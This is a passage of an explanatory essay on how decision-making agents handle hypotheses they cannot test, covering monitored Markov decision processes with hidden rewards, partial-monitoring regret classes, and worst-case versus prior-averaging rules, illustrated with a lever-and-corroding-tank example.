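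Overconfidence is more dangerous, because the agent calculates every value from its own beliefs. Suppose every member of an ensemble puts the chance of corrosion at 0.5%, when the evidence supports 20%. The agent then calculates that perfect information is worth 0.5, which is less than it would give up for one sensor reading, so it pulls the lever at once. It expects to gain 9.5, but at a 20% chance of corrosion the expected result is a loss of 12.

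Xie and colleagues ran into a mild form of this problem. Early in a search, their model's parameters fluctuate as data arrive, which can trigger the stopping rule by accident. They therefore don't let the rule end the search during the first 20 trials. This gives a model time to settle, but it wouldn't correct an ensemble whose members all stay wrong in the same way.

A missing hypothesis has a similar effect. Suppose 30% of sensors are stuck on "safe", but the agent assumes they all work. After two "safe" readings, it puts the chance of corrosion at 1.5% and pulls. An agent that allowed for stuck sensors would put the chance at 9.9%, just too high to justify pulling. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) calls an agent's beliefs well-formed if they include the true distribution as a possibility. The paper relies on this condition to prove that the information an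 agent believes it can extract converges to the true amount.

A long run of "safe" readings would make a stuck sensor look suspicious, since a working one would rarely give 30 in a row. But the agent stops after two, based on its own calculation, so it never collects the readings that could reveal the error in that calculation. Where a mistake would do serious harm, it makes sense to take some readings only to test the model.

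An agent can also mistake slow learning for no learning. After n readings of the lamp's brightness, the next reading typically moves the average by about s/n, while the average is still off by about s/√n. With s = 1 and n = 100, the estimate moves by 0.01 but is off by 0.1. A rule that stops when successive estimates differ by less than 0.02 would stop here, although 10,000 readings would make the estimate ten times as accurate. Updating the model in smaller batches makes this mistake more likely, because each new version differs less from the one before.

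A better test is to compare the current model with the one from half as much data. For an average, the typical gap between the two is s/√n, the same size as the remaining error. If the gap is still large enough to affect the decision, more data will probably help.

Even this comparison fails when losses are rare. With the earlier lever that loses 994 about once in a thousand pulls, the agent will probably see no loss in 400 pulls. If so, its average will be the same after 400 pulls as after 200, and still too high. A value calculation can do better, but only if the agent's hypotheses include losses it has never seen.

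## What should the agent do about hypotheses it can never test?

The agent should first check whether the hypotheses are really untestable, because it is easy to mistake rare evidence for evidence that doesn't exist. If it can't test them with its present observations, it should look for a new source of evidence. If no new source is worth pursuing, it has to choose by comparing the possible mistakes, and every way of comparing them relies on some judgement that the agent can't check against its own data.

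### Rarely visible or never visible?

Suppose an agent presses a button to get a reading from a gauge that may be dead. A working gauge responds to 5% of presses, so the probability that it stays silent for n presses in a row is 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at the 59th press. If a working gauge responded to only 1% of presses, that would take 299 silent presses, and at 0.1% it would take 2,995.

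In general, n failures make rates above about 3/n implausible. No finite run of failures rules out every lower rate.

A prior lets the agent put a probability on "dead", but the result depends on which response rates it considers for a working gauge. Suppose it starts at even odds between a dead gauge and a working one. If it assumes that working gauges respond to 5% of presses, then after 59 silent presses it is 95% sure that the gauge is dead. If it assumes 0.1%, it is 51% sure.

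The alarm that rings once or never, which Viteri and colleagues used to study curiosity, has the same problem. Their prior gives "never" a probability of one half and makes each possible delay half as likely as the one before. After ten silent checks, the agent is 99.9% sure the alarm will never ring. But silence never rules out a later ring, so any rule for turning silence into an answer has at least a one-half chance of being wrong in some world.

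### Rewards the agent can't see

Reinforcement learning usually assumes that the agent sees every reward it earns. In *Beyond Optimism*, Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) drop that assumption and study the monitored Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the agent's action. The monitored version adds a monitor, which has its own states and determines whether the agent sees the reward. Rewards the agent doesn't see still count toward its total. For example, if a supervisor scores a robot's work and then goes home, the robot still has the same task, but it no longer sees its scores.

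Many agents explore through optimism, which means assuming the best about whatever they have rarely tried. This normally corrects itself, because the agent sees a reward that either confirms the high estimate or lowers it. If the reward is hidden, the agent can't check the estimate this way, so any error remains.

In an example from Parisi and colleagues, an agent stands in a corridor with a small coin nearby and a large coin far away. It can see what a coin is worth only after pressing a button, which reduces its total reward. An optimistic agent starts with the same high estimate for both coins, so it takes the nearer one. It doesn't see the reward, so its estimate stays high and it takes the same coin next time. It never presses the button because doing so seems only to reduce its reward. Thompson sampling, which follows one model drawn from the posterior, also never presses the button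 if that isn't the best action in any of the models.

The agent in the corridor could learn the truth by giving up some reward. But if an agent can never see a reward, optimism makes it keep returning without learning anything about that reward. A typical uncertainty bonus is β/√N, where N counts how often the agent has seen the reward. The bonus never shrinks for a reward that is never seen, because N never grows.

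### Trying for a while, then assuming the worst

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that limits this search and divides the agent's time into two kinds of episode.

In an observing episode, the agent ignores its task and tries to see rewards that it has never seen. For each action in each situation, it computes an upper bound on the chance that the action will reveal such a reward. After n failures, the bound is

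1 − e^(−β/n),

where β sets how cautious the bound is. The agent plans a route towards places where this bound is high or where it has little experience of what its actions do. If β is 3, the bound is roughly the usual 95% limit:

| Failed attempts | Upper bound on the chance of seeing the reward |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

In an optimising episode, the agent pursues its task. It stays optimistic about rewards it has seen at least once, but assigns the lowest possible value to every reward it has never seen.

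The agent should aim for a policy that does as well as possible in the worst world it can't rule out. If it can observe every reward somewhere, only one world remains, and it should aim for the best policy in that world.

The algorithm needs both kinds of episode. In tests by Kazemipour and colleagues, a purely optimistic agent kept returning to cells with hidden rewards. An agent that was pessimistic from the start did well when a single look always revealed a visible reward, but when looks succeeded only 5% of the time, the agent gave up too early on rewards it could have seen.

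### What the guarantee covers

Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent's policy is within ε of this worst-case optimum at all but a limited number of steps. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the limit is

S × A × H / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ).

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the maximum length of an episode, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much the agent values later rewards. The new quantity is ρ, the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward. If ρ is 5% instead of 100%, the limit is 20 times as large. Rewards the agent can never see don't affect ρ.

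Some dependence on ρ is unavoidable. Kazemipour and colleagues study a simpler problem, where each pull of a lever shows its payoff with probability ρ. They prove that every reliable method needs a number of pulls proportional to 1/ρ in the worst case.

The limit is far too large to use as a forecast. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(ε³(1 − γ)⁵) alone is 10¹³.

The theorem also seems to have a gap, because it sets the number of observing episodes without using ρ. Suppose lever A visibly pays 0, and lever B pays 1 but shows its payoff only once in a trillion pulls. If the observing episodes allow a million pulls, the agent will almost certainly never see B's payoff. It will then assume the worst about B and choose A forever, even though B is better and its payoff can be observed. The number of observing episodes would have to grow with 1/ρ to cover such cases.

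The version used in the experiments never stops observing completely. By episode k, the agent aims to have spent about 200 × ln k episodes observing. That is nearly all of the first 1,460 episodes, but only about 2,770 of the first million. In principle, the agent therefore sees every visible reward eventually. If it gets one attempt per observing episode, it needs about 3 million episodes in total for a 95% chance of having seen a reward that appears 0.1% of the time. For a reward that appears 0.01% of the time, it needs about 10⁶⁵ episodes, so in practice the agent will treat that reward as invisible.

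### How well the algorithm did

Kazemipour and colleagues compared their algorithm with the previous best method, from Parisi and colleagues, in which the agent keeps returning to whatever it has tried least. The new algorithm did better on 43 of 48 benchmarks and about as well on the other five.

None of those 48 benchmarks contains a reward that always stays hidden, so they mainly show that the algorithm explores efficiently. Hidden rewards were tested on a separate grid called Bottleneck, with a treasure worth 1, gold worth 0.1, a snake worth −10 and several cells whose rewards the agent could never see. The new algorithm learned to go to the treasure and avoid those cells, even when the visible rewards appeared only 5% of the time. The older method, with its recommended random starting estimates, kept visiting those cells because nothing ever corrected the estimates. The older method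 can also learn to avoid them if it starts with pessimistic estimates, but it was slower than the new algorithm in most versions of the test. With a description of how the monitor works supplied in advance, the new algorithm needed 30% fewer steps.

The hidden cells in Bottleneck were worth −10, as the algorithm assumes. The test therefore shows that the agent can learn to be pessimistic, but not what the agent loses when its pessimism is mistaken. Kazemipour and colleagues illustrate this loss with a choice between a snake, some gold and a third option that hides either a snake or a treasure. Their agent takes the gold, even if the third option hides the treasure.

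### Games in which nothing can be learned

Partial monitoring is a more general theory of choices whose results stay hidden. In each round, a learner picks an action and the world produces an outcome, which together determine the learner's loss and a signal. The learner knows how the loss and signal are determined, but sees only the signal. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss it would have had by repeating the single best action in every round.

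Antos, Bartók and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games*, sorted nearly all games with two outcomes by how fast the regret must grow in the worst case. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) completed the classification for any finite number of outcomes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the classes are:

| Class | Regret over T rounds | Regret over a million rounds | Example |
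| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivial | 0 | 0 | One action is best whatever happens |
| Easy | √T | 1,000 | Tasting apples to find rotten ones |
| Hard | T^(2/3) | 10,000 | Paying for the correct label of an email |
| Hopeless | T | 1,000,000 | No action reveals anything about the outcome |

Easy games differ from hard ones in how much the agent must lose to get information. A grower loses 1 by selling a rotten apple, and also by tasting a healthy one, because nobody will buy it afterwards. Tasting a rotten apple is the right choice, so the grower sometimes learns without losing anything. A spam filter loses 1 every time it asks for a label and nothing when it guesses correctly, so it can never learn without a loss.

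For such games, *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023) recommends choosing actions that minimise the squared expected regret divided by the information gained. With finitely many actions, this is nearly the best any method can do in the worst case. Optimism and Thompson sampling don't have that guarantee.

No method can guarantee that average regret falls to zero in a hopeless game, and the tank problem is an example. Suppose the earlier payoffs apply every day: 10 for pulling the lever if the tank is safe, −100 for pulling it if that corrodes the tank, and 0 for not pulling. If the agent pulls with probability q, its average regret per day is 10(1 − q) if the tank is safe and 100q if it corrodes. The larger of the two is smallest at q = 1/11, where both are about 9.1. No strategy can keep average regret below that in both cases,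 however many days the agent plays. If the agent could inspect the tank and learn the outcome in exchange for a fixed deduction from its payoff, the game would be hard instead of hopeless, and the agent could bring its average regret per day down to zero over time.

Calling such games "hopeless" is harsh, because regret compares the agent with someone who knew the answer. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019) mention in *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring* that some researchers use a different standard for these games. Rustichini's (1999) version compares the learner with the best it could guarantee given what it can learn from its signals. Under that standard, an agent that always leaves the lever alone makes no mistake.

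### Assuming the worst

With a 20% chance of corrosion, the main decision rules all lead an agent to leave the lever alone. An agent that assumes the worst leaves it because pulling could lose 100, and an agent that averages leaves it because pulling is worth −12 on average. An agent that waits by default also leaves it. The rules can lead to different choices when corrosion is less likely or when the agent loses something by waiting.

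At a 0.5% chance of corrosion, pulling is worth 9.45 on average. An agent that assumes the worst still refuses to pull, and would refuse even if the chance were one in a billion. It considers a list of possible worlds without using their probabilities, so a carelessly chosen list can prevent it from acting.

An example from Kirschner and colleagues shows how much the list of hypotheses matters. Two actions always produce the same useless signal, but the first gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0 whatever the outcome, so the learner should take the first. Now suppose the learner also considers worlds in which the second action gives the higher reward. The feedback is unchanged, but the game goes from trivial to hopeless because the learner can't see its rewards and, whatever it does, loses some reward in every round in at least one possible world.

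Someone could equally imagine that the tank explodes unless the agent pulls the lever. Both choices then have a disastrous worst case, and the agent's decision depends on which imagined disaster is worse.

The usual remedy is to consider only credible hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues' imitator, for example, ignores models whose posterior probability is too low. This keeps invented dangers from dominating the agent's decisions, but it makes the agent rely on probabilities again, and for untestable hypotheses these come entirely from the prior.

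### Averaging over the prior

An agent that averages pulls the lever if its prior is below the earlier limit of 1 in 11, or 9.1%. If one designer sets the prior at 5% and another at 20%, the first designer's agent always pulls the lever and the second's never does.

How the agent uses the prior also matters. If the chance of corrosion is 20%, a Thompson sampling agent will pull 80% of the time, because pulling is best in every model where the tank is safe. It expects to lose 9.6 per step. Thompson sampling works well where experience corrects the posterior, but here the posterior never changes.

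Neural networks introduce untestable priors that nobody specified. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, trained a simulated robot to water plants in a room where it saw its rewards only in the left half. Those rewards alone couldn't show whether plants on the right needed water. The robot's network treated them like the plants on the left, which was correct, and the robot did almost equally well on both sides.

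They then added cacti to the right half only, with a penalty for watering them. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the other plants, although the two looked different in its input. It was generalising as before, and nothing it observed could show that this was now harmful.

A designer can defend a prior with evidence from elsewhere. If a factory has opened 1,000 similar tanks and found 50 corroded, that supports a prior of 5%, although this tank may be unusual. The designer can also check whether the decision depends on the exact figure. If reasonable estimates run from 15% to 40%, all of them favour leaving the lever alone. If they run from 5% to 20%, the decision depends on which estimate the agent uses, and someone should examine the prior before the agent acts.

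### Between the average and the worst case

Mohammedalamen and Bowling also tested a compromise. The agent draws N models of the reward and judges a policy by its average result in the k worst of them. If k equals N, this is ordinary averaging. If k is 1 and N is large, it is close to assuming the worst. For the tank, the rules give these limits:

| Rule | The agent pulls if the chance of corrosion is below |
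| --- | --- |
| Average over all models | 9.1% |
| Average of the worst 5 of 10 | 4.5% |
| Worst 1 of 10 | 0.9% |
| Worst case | Never pulls |

They tested the compromise in a garden where the robot saw rewards for ordinary plants and cacti, but not for some unfamiliar plants in the unmonitored half. The samples came from an ensemble of 500 reward models. A robot with a single reward model watered one unfamiliar type about four times per episode. The 5-of-10 and 1-of-10 rules each cut this to about a fifth, while the robot watered ordinary plants somewhat more often than before.

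That is the intended behaviour, though the results measure how often the agent watered, not whether the unfamiliar plants needed water. The method also depends on the models in the ensemble disagreeing about what the agent can't test. If all 500 models had wrongly predicted that a plant needed water, the agent would have watered it even under the 1-of-10 rule.

### Keeping the default or accepting a stated risk

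An agent with a default action needs neither a list of worlds nor a prior, because somebody has chosen the action in advance. But if the default is never to pull the lever, the agent misses out on 10 every day when the tank is safe. Not pulling may also do damage. Suppose the machine cools a store of medicine, and each day without a pull has a payoff of −20. Pulling is then better than the default, because its average payoff is −12.

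Waiting is easiest to justify when it keeps options open. An agent that waits can still pull tomorrow if someone fits a window to the tank, but it can't undo any corrosion that occurs in the meantime. The agent should therefore choose a reversible default, estimate the harm from each day of waiting, and set a date for a person to review the decision.

Alternatively, the designer can set a limit on acceptable risk and let the agent act below it. With a limit of 1%, the agent would leave this lever alone but pull one with a 0.5% chance of corrosion. The limit should apply to the combined risk of everything the agent does, since small risks add up. If 100 tanks each have an independent 1% chance of corroding, the chance that at least one corrodes is 63%.

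Stating a limit gives other people a number they can question and change, but it doesn't make the probability behind it more accurate. If damage is visible, 3,000 pulls without any would suggest that the rate is below about 0.1%. If nobody can see the damage, those pulls provide no evidence about the rate, and an agent that counted them as successes would wrongly persuade itself to take the risk.

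### Getting new evidence

The agent can make the hypotheses testable only by adding a new sensor or consulting an informed adviser, and either has to be worth its price. The sensor in the earlier example was worth paying for at a 20% chance of corrosion, but wouldn't be at 0.5%.

In some of the benchmarks that Kazemipour and colleagues used, the agent has to act to see its reward. In one, it gets a penalty of 0.2 each time it asks to see the reward. In another, one of four experts is present at a time, and the agent has to call the right one.

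An agent that takes a penalty to gather evidence also has to apply that evidence when it gathers none. Mohammedalamen and Bowling penalized their robot 0.2 per step for seeing its rewards. A robot that learned to predict rewards soon stopped requesting to see them and continued to water plants correctly. One that treated every hidden reward as zero never stopped requesting, because it assigned no value to watering a plant unless it saw the reward.

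New evidence also rests on an assumption that the agent can't test. The guarantees for monitored decision processes assume that the monitor shows either the true reward or nothing, and a sensor stuck on "safe" breaks that assumption. An engineer can reduce this problem by testing the sensor on tanks she can open. The agent then only has to assume that the sensor works the same way on the sealed tank, which is usually much safer than guessing about corrosion.

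Some evidence is available only once, like the startup inspection in the alarm example. Before giving up the chance to collect such evidence, an agent should check whether any later decision will depend on it.
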